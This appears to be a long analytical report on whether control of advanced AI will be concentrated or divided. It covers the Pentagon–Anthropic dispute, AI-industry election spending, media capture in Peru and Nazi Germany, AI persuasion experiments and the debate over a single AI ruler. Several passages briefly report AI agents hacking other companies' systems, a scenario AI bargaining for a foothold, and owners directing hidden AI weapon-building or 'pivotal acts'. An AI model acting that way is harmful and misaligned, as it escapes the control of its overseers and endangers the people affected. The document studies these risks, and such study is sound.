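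The dispute was unresolved in late November. Anthropic argued in its petition for a rehearing that the appeals ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has overturned three major rulings that favoured the executive.

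Anthropic went public on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. The next day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the Pentagon was not using Claude for war or supply chain activities. Both details come from Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost that draws on CNBC's reporting.

Neither side forced the other to give in. Anthropic kept its limits and its other customers, with considerable help from the California court. The department gave up Claude for most military work but kept its demand for unrestricted use. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. Using several suppliers, as Forethought recommends, protects an army against secret loyalties, but it also makes it easy to replace a supplier that refuses for good reasons.

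A refusal would be much stronger if every leading developer made it. OpenAI and Google employees took a step in that direction by filing a brief supporting Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They filed in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, and could not commit their employers to anything.

### From an employees' letter to a voluntary accord

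In July 2026, employees also tried to influence the speed of development with a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Amodei called for companies to pace their work on new models, and Altman and Elon Musk backed him, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The executives were now using the employees' word, but OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, which may have influenced the executives more than the letter did.

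In 2023, OpenAI's employees successfully used a threat to join Microsoft, which was credible because they wanted to carry on with the same work under the same boss. Staff who want the whole industry to slow down can't easily use the same threat, because a researcher who moves to another company in protest at the pace of development helps that company go faster.

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors to check whether their AI systems behave as intended, and to try to stop those systems from hacking into others. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that signing was voluntary and that the accord seems to have no legal force. Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, although some industry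 leaders have asked for it.

Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. El Cronista lists three other members: Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. According to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026), Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. The body reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its job is to coordinate federal policy and deal with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, but Trump's announcement gave it no stated powers or role in enforcing the accord.

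The body fails Madison's test of independence because every named member except Vance owes their post to the president. Michael wrote the memorandum that justified Anthropic's designation, and he now helps coordinate the government's dealings with the company. A firm that wanted to resist a request from this body would have to consider what happened to Anthropic.

The accord does little to help the companies coordinate either. Each might be willing to slow down if the others did, but a company that breaks its promise faces no stated penalty. Its rivals could at least learn of the breach through independent audits.

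### Company money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who writes the law by funding two opposing networks of super PACs. These political committees can spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. Most of the figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
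|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules for AI | Stricter oversight |
| Prominent backers | Greg Brockman of OpenAI; the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic; Dario Amodei |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending on Alex Bores' primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

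Official records give a lower total because they cover only some of the money. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracked the spending in Federal Election Commission records, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the findings. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores' race. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash.

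The political network Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported raising only $50.3 million directly (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). The network includes other committees and a non-profit arm that can run advertisements without naming its donors. It also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

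Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost his Democratic primary in June even though Public First spent almost twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. The high success rate of Leading the Future's candidates is weaker evidence of its influence than it seems, because many of them held safe seats. Other candidates accepted its support but kept their own views. For example, it spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose.

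The money may be more useful for blocking laws than for passing them. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A company that wants to keep the present rules needs to win over only 41 senators, while its opponents need 60 senators, a majority of the House and usually the president.

OpenAI's employees had more success opposing this spending than opposing the pace of development. Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but withdrew the second donation after the Bores race because so many employees objected. He depended on their work, although no law or company rule required him to listen to them.

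Voters also had more direct influence over AI than they seemed to. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, which limits where companies can put the computing power they need. Companies can build elsewhere as long as enough places allow it, so these restrictions slow AI development more than they steer it.

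One election shows little about what the companies could do if they treated politics as a matter of survival, because they could spend far more than either AI network did in 2026. Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the midterms, nearly four times as much as both networks together. A thousand times Public First's spending would be $63 billion, or about 3% of Anthropic's value when it first sold shares, though a company can't turn all its market value into cash.

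### How long a developer stays ahead

If one company pulled far ahead, the others would have much less power to check it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that the lead in its measure of general capability changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. Open models trailed the best models by about four months.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's condition for a successful attack can be roughly applied to these figures. If a rival catches up in seven weeks and needs another month to defend itself, an attack would have to take less than about eleven weeks to succeed. Against a country or an opposition group that had only open models, the leader would have about five months. The big developers are therefore better placed to check one another than outsiders are to check any of them.

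An average lead of seven weeks can include a few much longer leads, and the same few companies can alternate in first place without sharing power with anyone else. A public ranking can also omit a system that its developer keeps private, like the chief executive's model in Kastner's story.

GPT-6 Astra shows why access matters as much as rank. In September 2026, OpenAI said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its own safety rules. Many customers could use the model, but their version refused advanced hacking requests. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, an Axios report, said only a small group of testers would have the full capabilities. Two companies with the same score could therefore have very different powers if one of them also had the unrestricted version.

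There are good reasons not to release hacking tools to everyone, as Forethought accepts. But a company that chooses the testers also decides who can defend themselves and who can examine the company's systems with equally strong tools.

Anthropic is also in this position. It had a capability that no other company had, and this gave it influence that its contract terms had not. In April, it announced it would provide its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work, and it gave some government agencies access. This helped keep officials talking to the company while the department was calling it a security risk. Michael himself described Mythos as "a separate national security moment" for the government to handle as a whole.

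### Which view each finding favours

The events support different views, and some support more than one.

| Finding | View it favours | What limits the support |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff and Microsoft reversed the board's decision | Factions check one another | They protected the chief executive, and AI could make the staff easier to replace |
| Anthropic kept its limits and survived the government's sanctions | Factions check one another | The survival depended partly on a court, and one designation remains in force |
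| The department could turn to suppliers without those limits | One faction takes control | The department is still only one buyer, and courts and Congress can restrict its uses |
| The accord is voluntary, and the president's own officials staff the body set up after it | One faction takes control | The body has no stated powers that the president could abuse |
| AI money paid for both sides of the election and often failed | Factions check one another | The companies could spend much more |
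| The capability lead changed hands 17 times | Factions check one another | The measure covers general capability and may miss private systems |
| OpenAI limits who can use Astra's full cyber capabilities | One faction takes control | Anthropic has a comparable model, and some agencies can use it |

Mutual checks succeeded more often than they failed in these cases, but most of them worked because someone still needed other people. Microsoft wanted OpenAI's researchers, Brockman gave way to his staff, and the department had to persuade Anthropic because it couldn't produce Claude by itself. Ball and Forethought expect AI to remove this kind of dependence, so these cases are weak evidence of what will happen once it does.

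None of these disputes directly tested the view that AI systems will gain from human rivalry, because the systems were not trying to win anything. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents is more relevant. But the Pentagon's behaviour fits one step in the argument, that a faction may keep using an AI system it claims to distrust. Michael's memorandum described Claude as a "black box controlled by a hostile party", yet the military kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after talks with the company collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker.

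How much this supports the third view depends on whether the distrust was real. Lin concluded that it was not, and that officials wanted to make an example of the company. If she is right, the department kept using a system it privately thought was safe. If the department meant what it wrote, it took a system it considered dangerous into a war because it had no ready replacement.

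## How media and propaganda shift the balance

A faction can stop a rival only if it learns what the rival is doing, and it usually needs to know that others know it too. Outsiders know about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic because the two sides argued in court and reporters covered it. If the dispute had stayed private, the OpenAI and Google employees who backed Anthropic would have had nothing to respond to.

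Suppose a company's chief executive is secretly gaining control of its AI system. The staff and the board could stop him together, but neither could alone. Each gains 20 if both act and loses 30 if it acts alone. If the staff think there is a 50% chance that the board will act, they would lose 5 on average by acting (0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 30), so they wait. The board may be waiting for the same reason, even if every director knows what the chief executive is doing. A front-page story that everybody knows everybody has read might raise the staff's estimate to 80%, and they would then gain 10 on average by acting (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30).

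Economists call a fact "common knowledge" when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Media capture is the control of news outlets by those the outlets should hold to account. It lets a faction prevent common knowledge without keeping a perfect secret.

### What Peru's spy chief paid for television

In the 1990s, Peru had elections, opposition parties, courts and privately owned newspapers and television channels. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service for President Alberto Fujimori, bribed people in all of these institutions. He demanded receipts, made some people sign contracts and filmed them taking the money, so that anyone who turned on him would also incriminate themselves. McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records in *How to Subvert Democracy* to compare the bribes he paid between 1998 and 2000.

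| | Typical monthly payment | Total per month | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 | 10 of the 69 opposition members of Congress |
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 for senior judges | About $250,000, a guess from incomplete records | Three of the five Supreme Court judges |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the largest | Over $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

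McMillan and Zoido think Montesinos had to pay television owners more mainly because they had more bargaining power. Once he had his majority in Congress, one more refusal made no difference to him, so no politician could charge very much. But a single television channel that refused could ruin everything he had bought from the others by showing the public what he was doing. Television owners were also richer than judges, which may have made them more expensive to bribe, although their channels were heavily in debt.

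The other checks also depended on television. The government had little to fear from an honest judge if nobody heard him, and it could use the captured press to slander him. When an opposition candidate held a press conference, none of the channels that Montesinos controlled showed it, and Montesinos said that it "never existed."

Channel 2 received $500,000 a month. In return, it let Montesinos review each day's news before broadcast and agreed to show nothing about election candidates without his written approval. Its previous owner, Baruch Ivcher, said he had turned down $19 million for a similar veto. After Ivcher's channel reported on torture within the intelligence service and on Montesinos' income, the government took away his citizenship. Because only citizens could own a television channel, a compliant judge then gave control of Channel 2 to minority shareholders. This silenced Ivcher,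 but people demonstrated in Lima and the US House of Representatives condemned it, so bribery was usually the better method.

Montesinos left one small cable station, Channel N, alone. It had only tens of thousands of subscribers, and its owner, the newspaper *El Comercio*, was financially sound and valued its reputation. In September 2000, opposition politicians obtained a tape of Montesinos paying a congressman $15,000 to change sides. Channel N showed it repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people who didn't subscribe. The other channels then broadcast it, perhaps because so many people had already seen or heard about it. Fujimori then fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

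The bribes are good evidence of what Montesinos feared, but they don't directly measure how much each institution restrained him. Judges could be bribed cheaply partly because the government had moved 73% of them into temporary posts, where it could dismiss them. Exposure doesn't always bring down a government. In Ukraine, secret recordings implicated President Leonid Kuchma in harassing opponents and manipulating votes, but he survived the protests that followed. Fujimori was already weak because growth had slowed and he had just won an election that many people thought was rigged.

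The tape was also much harder to deny than a newspaper story. A leader in the same position today could claim that AI had generated the video, and at least some supporters would believe it.

Chatbots could make the media harder or easier to capture than they were in Peru. If people get their news from five competing assistants, a faction with something to hide has to win over all five owners, and the last one to agree can demand a very high price. If almost everyone uses the same assistant, the faction has only one owner to bribe or threaten. Chatbots also inform people separately. A viewer who sees a bribe on the evening news knows that millions of others are watching, but someone who hears about it in a private chat doesn't know what the system has told anyone else. Chatbots could therefore give every citizen accurate information and still create much less common knowledge than television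 did.

### German radio before and after 1933

German radio gives a better measure of how much control of a medium changes opinion, because its political content changed twice. Until 1929, stations broadcast mostly music, lectures and weather. The democratic Weimar government then added political news that favoured its own side and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his party took over the stations. He had previously had no access to radio, but he spoke on it 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

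Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, estimated radio signal strength in more than 900 districts from the location and power of transmitters. They compared how the Nazi vote changed in districts with stronger and weaker signals, allowing for differences in population, occupations, unemployment and earlier voting.

| Election | Slant of radio news | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
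|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | For the Weimar government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | For the Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

Radio added 2.9 percentage points to the Nazi vote in 1933, about a quarter of the party's gain since the previous November. That is a large effect for five weeks of broadcasts, given that only about a third of households had a radio in 1934. But the Nazis would have remained by far the largest party without it. They were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking their opponents' meetings at the time.

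Transmitters stood in or near big cities, so districts with good reception differed from the rest in other ways. Adena and colleagues checked for this by looking at the 1928 election, when radio was still apolitical. They found that signal strength had no effect on the Nazi vote that year, which makes it more likely that later differences in the vote came from the broadcasts.

Propaganda could also backfire. Later in the 1930s, radio propaganda increased the number of anti-Semitic letters to a Nazi newspaper and the number of deportations of Jews, which at that stage mostly followed denunciations by ordinary Germans. The effect was strongest in towns that had attacked their Jewish residents during the Black Death, about 600 years earlier. In towns with a medieval Jewish community but no such attacks, radio propaganda reduced both.

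Franz von Papen, an earlier chancellor, made it easier for Hitler to take over radio. In the second half of 1932, his cabinet centralised the regional stations under the interior ministry and ordered them to give ministers an hour of airtime a day. Those powers passed to the Nazis a few months later. Any government that gains the power to slant chatbots against extremists takes a similar risk, because the extremists might hold office next.

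### Dividing broadcasting among factions

A country can also divide a medium so that no faction controls all of it. In the Netherlands, Catholics, Protestants, socialists and liberals founded separate broadcasting associations in the 1920s, and in 1930 the government shared out most of the radio time among them. Each association made programmes for its own followers. A law of the late 1960s tied each association's airtime to its membership and made it easier for new associations to enter the system.

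This arrangement let each main group answer the others, and no group could silence the rest by capturing one newsroom. But many people heard mostly their own side, and anyone outside the main groups had little airtime. Once airtime depended on membership, some associations competed for members by offering light entertainment. The division also depended on the state. A government committee censored programmes before the Second World War, including the socialists', and in 1941 the German occupiers replaced the associations with a single broadcaster. The associations returned after the war.

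Italian parties divided the state's television channels among themselves. A 1975 law moved supervision of the state broadcaster, RAI, from the government to parliament, and the parties shared out its senior posts. The Christian Democrats dominated the first channel and the Socialists the second, and by the late 1980s the Communists had the third. Italians called this *lottizzazione*, the word for dividing land into building plots.

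Dividing Italy's state broadcaster, RAI, among the parties gave the Communists a national outlet, although the other parties had kept them out of government since 1947. But journalists often needed a party's backing to be promoted, and viewers had to watch several news programmes to hear every side. The parties also had little reason to expose habits they shared. It was mainly prosecutors in Milan who exposed a huge system of party bribery in 1992. The old parties soon collapsed, and the division lost its basis. Silvio Berlusconi, who owned the three largest private channels, became prime minister in 1994 and gained influence over the state channels as well. A 2015 law gave the government more say in choosing RAI's chief executive.

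Factions could divide AI in a similar way, for example by sharing a public pool of computing power so that each could train its own assistant. That would protect the factions with a share from one another. It would help everyone else only if at least one of those factions stood to gain by exposing the rest.

### AI against expert persuaders

A chatbot can argue with each person individually, which radio and television cannot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested how well leading models do this in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people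 who had chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's additional shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The experts had strong reasons to try hard. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Of these debaters, 43 returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Compared only with the AI systems in the same experiment, they trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 afterwards. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI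 average.

The AI systems seem to have won by providing more information. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across the experiments, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were very poor at noticing false claims.

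In the fourth experiment, AI competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the non-political chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence on average and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on attitudes faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations four and a half months later.

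If one in ten adults had a single conversation like these, average opinion in the country would move by about 1.3 points at first and 0.2 points after several months. Real conversations might change opinions less, because the participants were paid volunteers who typically stayed for 14 minutes, and few people would give a political chatbot that much time. The effect might be larger if people talked to the same assistant every day, but nobody has yet tested that over months.

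Propaganda with a short-lived effect would still help a faction that needed support for only a few days. Someone seizing power might want the public to hesitate until the new rulers controlled the ministries. An AI system bargaining for a foothold in a smaller country, as Agent-4 does in the AI Futures Project's scenario, might need to persuade only a few officials, and only once.

The results also differ from those for German radio, because AI had its largest advantage among people who initially disagreed with it. It persuaded 48% of these opponents, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. A chatbot can respond to each person's objections, whereas a broadcast is the same for everyone. But the participants discussed ordinary policy questions, and people may resist much more when an argument attacks their neighbours or their religion.

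### Attempts to slant the models

The developers of a persuasive AI system can choose which positions it will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this could concentrate influence even if every campaign had equal access to the best models, because the developers could have it argue for one side and refuse to argue for the other.

Elon Musk's company xAI provided the clearest examples in 2025, when several changes to its chatbot Grok became public. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and blamed an employee. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and the company started to publish them. In July, after Musk had complained about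 Grok's answers, xAI told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction.

All three changes came to light quickly, partly because they were so crude. Daniel Kokotajlo, interviewed in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), argues that a company that wanted to win votes for Republicans would give its model only a very slight tilt. He thinks researchers would have to look for such a tilt in users' opinions, because individual answers might seem normal. Publishing a model's instructions helps only a little, since the company could train the tilt into the model.

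States can influence a model without its developer's help. Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues found large amounts of text from Chinese state media in an open collection of training data. When they trained a model further on such text, it gave more favourable answers about China's government. State media publish constantly and are free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers or block the programs that gather training data. A developer that collects whatever is available may therefore train a government's views into its model by accident.

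China also regulates chatbots directly. Rules in force since August 2023 require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine the state. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of forbidden test questions but no more than 5% of acceptable ones. The second limit suggests that officials want chatbots to be useful as well as obedient. A national standard on the security of these services followed in November 2025.

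It is less clear how deep this control goes. Collier reports that a Chinese developer described the official line as a crude layer on models that otherwise reflect the same training data as Western ones. If so, people who run an open Chinese model on their own computers can avoid some of the censorship. Collier also thinks developers have found it surprisingly hard to move any model far from the mildly liberal views that seem to come with high-quality text, and that xAI has had only limited success in doing this with Grok.

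The US federal government has used its purchasing power to influence how language models handle politics. Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The White House budget office issued guidance that December and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The order doesn't cover what companies sell to the public, and the First Amendment would probably prevent the government from dictating that. But a company may not want to maintain two versions of a model, so the order could also affect the public one. The officials who decide whether a model is neutral also work for one of the sides it is supposed to treat neutrally.

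### What Kokotajlo expected by 2026

*What 2026 looks like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, predicted chip controls and reasoning chatbots fairly well. In the scenario, political campaigns train models on polling data to find content that pushes people towards a chosen view. Chatbots used to avoid controversial subjects, but developers now reward them for persuading users to adopt "better" opinions. By 2026, the internet has split into four territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Politicians grow up within these territories, and Western governments can barely function.

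There are only four because good propaganda models are expensive. Small groups find it easier to use a large company's software and accept its slant. In the story, a "Christian Coalition" builds its own email, social network and news service, but these are full of bugs, and its propaganda is years behind.

Much of this had not happened when Kokotajlo graded the scenario in 2026. He told Collier that he had "basically missed" on propaganda. Musk had bought Twitter and moved it to the right, but many left-wing users stayed, and AI did not cause others to leave for networks such as Bluesky. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had judged the AI propaganda prediction similarly in 2025, though its author, Scott Alexander, helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027* and was praising his record.

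Kokotajlo's best explanation for his mistaken forecast is that he extended a political trend too far. In 2021, technology companies seemed to be taking the left's side in moderation decisions. He expected that they would use AI for the same purpose and that the right would respond by building a separate internet. Instead, many companies stopped taking sides so openly, and some moved towards Trump. He had also assumed that governments and parties would adopt AI faster, but he is no longer sure they were slow.

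He is uncertain how much AI propaganda there is, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Part of the forecast may therefore have been too early rather than wrong. The prediction of a divided internet has been less accurate, at least in the West, and China's internet was separate long before chatbots existed.

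### What owners, advertisers, parties and users want

The owner of a general-purpose chatbot usually earns more by selling to everyone. A company whose model openly promoted one party would lose many customers who vote for the other, and would have to deal with that other party after an election. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are trying to stay on reasonable terms with both parties for this reason. The main exceptions are owners who care more about politics than profit, or who expect a favour worth more than the customers they lose. Peru's indebted television owners were in the second group, and an AI company that depends on a government for contracts, power supplies or export licences could be too.

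Advertisers tend to want a large audience and little controversy, so they also discourage outlets from campaigning openly. But they don't reliably protect an outlet's independence. The state became Peru's biggest advertiser under Fujimori, and Montesinos used its spending to reward friendly outlets. A chatbot funded by advertising might learn to criticize its largest advertisers less without anyone at the company asking for it.

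A party would gain from a model that favours it but lose more from one that favours its rivals. Two parties with similar chances of winning might therefore accept a neutral model that both can inspect, much as the Italian parties accepted a share of RAI, the public broadcaster. A party that expects to stay in power has less reason to agree.

Users want useful answers, and many dislike being lectured. These preferences discourage obvious slant, but they give little protection against flattery, or against false claims that users can't detect. Kokotajlo heard from someone at OpenAI that its product teams were in effect training ChatGPT to keep users and sell upgrades. That account is second-hand, but most consumer businesses have the same incentive. It could lead a company to train a model that agrees with everyone, which would push people with different political views further apart without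 serving any faction.

Rose Hadshar of Forethought worries about the information that reaches a few important groups. In an interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, she said that events may soon move too fast for people to follow without AI to filter the news for them. Journalists and judges would need these filters as much as anyone, and a slanted one could weaken the courts and the press at once. She suggests giving journalists, legislatures and courts access to the strongest models, so that the executive isn't the only branch that has them. She is more concerned about a filter that is biased but still good enough to rely on than about obviously untrustworthy AI, which people might stop using and so avoid some of the harm.

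### Whether rival messages cancel out

If every faction has a persuasive AI system, their efforts might cancel one another out. Something like this happens in many elections, including the 2026 midterms, where AI money funded both sides. A voter who hears the same number of claims from each side may end up with roughly the same opinion he started with.

On a stronger version of the argument, one side could have nearly as much influence as the other even if it produced far less content. Suppose groups that want people to stay in charge pay for 1% of all AI-written content, and groups that want AI systems to take over pay for the other 99%. People have limited time to read and watch, and 1% of a huge supply would more than fill it. If both sides' content is about equally engaging, most people would presumably choose content from the groups that want people to stay in charge.

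Supporters of this argument draw a contrast with eighteenth-century France, where aristocrats read Voltaire even though he mocked their privileges, partly because few writers who flattered them were nearly as witty. If AI makes witty writing easy to produce, every side can have its own, and audiences no longer have to put up with hostile ideas to be entertained.

The argument depends on how quickly extra spending stops making content better. Suppose content reaches half its maximum appeal when a side spends 0.1% of the total budget, so that its appeal is *s*/(*s* + 0.1) for a share of *s* percent. The side with 1% of the budget then reaches 91% of the maximum (1/1.1), and its rival reaches almost 100%. If reaching half the maximum takes 10% of the budget, the small side reaches only 9% (1/11), while its rival reaches 91% (99/109). Nobody knows which of these figures for the halfway point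 is closer to the truth. In the persuasion experiments, AI improved on skilled humans mostly by supplying more claims, so a side that can afford many more conversations may keep an advantage even if each of its messages is no better.

A small faction also has to reach people. Montesinos kept an opposition candidate's press conference off the main channels, so he didn't need better arguments. The Weimar government didn't need to be very good at radio while it kept the Nazis off the air, and neither did the Nazis once they had shut out everyone else. Channel N helped bring down a government despite its tiny audience, which gives the 1% argument some support. But it had a tape that no rival could match, and activists who carried it into the streets. If a few companies own the assistants that most people use to find information, those assistants might never recommend a small faction's content,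 even if it is excellent.

Even messages that do cancel out can help one side. Before the tape appeared, Montesinos answered accusations in print with denials and counter-accusations, and many Peruvians couldn't tell who was right. In the example of the staff and the board, a front-page story leads the staff to think the board is 80% likely to act. If the chief executive's AI systems produce enough plausible denials to bring that estimate back to 50%, the staff will wait. He doesn't have to persuade them he is innocent, because he gets what he wants if nobody acts.

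## Whether divided or undivided control carries more risk of catastrophe

A chief executive who kept his staff and board waiting in this way could end up in sole control of the world's most powerful AI system. Most writers want to prevent that. A few think sole control might be safer than leaving such systems with several rival groups, because any one of them could start a war or release a weapon that kills everyone.

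The two sides of this debate often have different catastrophes in mind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses all meaningful influence over its long-term future and any realistic way to regain it, although people might still be healthy and rich. Rivals with powerful weapons mainly threaten extinction or collapse, while a single ruler mainly threatens permanent disempowerment. The choice between divided and undivided control therefore depends partly on how much worse extinction or collapse would be than living comfortably under a ruler nobody can remove.

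### Why many holders could be dangerous

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a post on LessWrong, starts from the hopeful assumption that developers learn to build AI systems that reliably follow orders. It predicts that the people in charge will choose obedient systems over systems with good values of their own, because they like power and because an obedient system is probably easier to build and correct.

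The first group with such a system could try to stop anyone else from building one, a move that AI safety researchers call a "pivotal act". But if AI improves gradually, the group might have only fairly ordinary means, such as hacking rival projects and then monitoring the world for new ones. Trying this could fail or lead to nuclear war, so the group might hold back. More groups would then get systems that can improve themselves. Eventually, one owner might tell its system to hide, build robot factories out of sight, make itself more intelligent and attack when it was ready.

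The post compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others, although all would be better off if nobody did. The players get only one round, because a successful attacker leaves nobody able to retaliate. Each additional player makes an attack more likely. According to the post, the worst person is likely to attack first, since more decent people would hesitate to risk mass killing for a better chance of winning.

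The nuclear powers have avoided this outcome so far, but there are only nine of them. After discussing the post with readers, its author concluded that a handful of governments with superintelligent systems might also survive for a while, but not indefinitely unless the systems found a way to cooperate that people haven't thought of.

One commenter saw a tension in the argument that it is dangerous for many groups to hold advanced AI. If the first attack wins, a pivotal act should also work, so the first group could take control before any rival caught up. If a pivotal act is too difficult, a later attack should be too. The author replied that a pivotal act could succeed and still be difficult and bloody, so cautious people might put it off until someone worse was ready to try. Even so, the author came to expect that the first group would probably attempt one, which would be an early attempt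 at undivided control.

Supporters of undivided control doubt that good defences could make wide access safe. A society would need a defence against every weapon a superintelligence might invent, and a single gap could be fatal. A few trusted organisations could keep stronger AI to protect everyone else, but an organisation that can reliably stop all the others could probably also rule them. Governments could instead watch every computer and factory for signs of weapons work. As the equipment got smaller and cheaper, this would require surveillance almost everywhere, and whoever ran it would have something close to undivided control.

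Several groups might share the surveillance. Encryption could hide most of the information from all of them, and AI systems would answer only narrow questions, such as whether a laboratory was making a dangerous virus. This arrangement resembles the "mutually suspicious" defences in the Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future*. Nobody has shown that it would work against a superintelligent opponent, but it is the most direct answer to the claim that safety requires a single ruler.

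The argument also has a limited scope. Even some supporters of undivided control think wide access to today's open models probably makes the world safer, but they don't think the same of systems that can invent new weapons or build better AI without human help.

### Whether secure power improves people

The obvious objection to a single ruler is that power corrupts. Supporters reply that most of this corruption comes from having to compete for power. A king who lost his throne might also lose his life and his family, so he had reason to attack anyone who could threaten him. Someone who owned an obedient superintelligence and had no rivals would have nobody to fear, and so would not have that reason to attack.

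They think greed and ignorance explain much of the rest. Leopold II's regime in the Congo brutalised people to get rubber, but a ruler with superintelligent machines could have all the rubber he wanted without forcing anyone to work. Many of the worst famines under dictators owed more to bad information than to malice. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised Nikita Khrushchev he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years. An honest AI adviser would have warned Khrushchev that the promise was impossible.

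Generosity would also cost such a ruler almost nothing. Most people give at least a little to strangers, and a tiny share of a superintelligent economy could make everyone rich. The ruler would only have to wish other people slightly more good than harm. Supporters of this argument expect him to improve further over decades or centuries by listening to critics and asking his AI system whether they were right.

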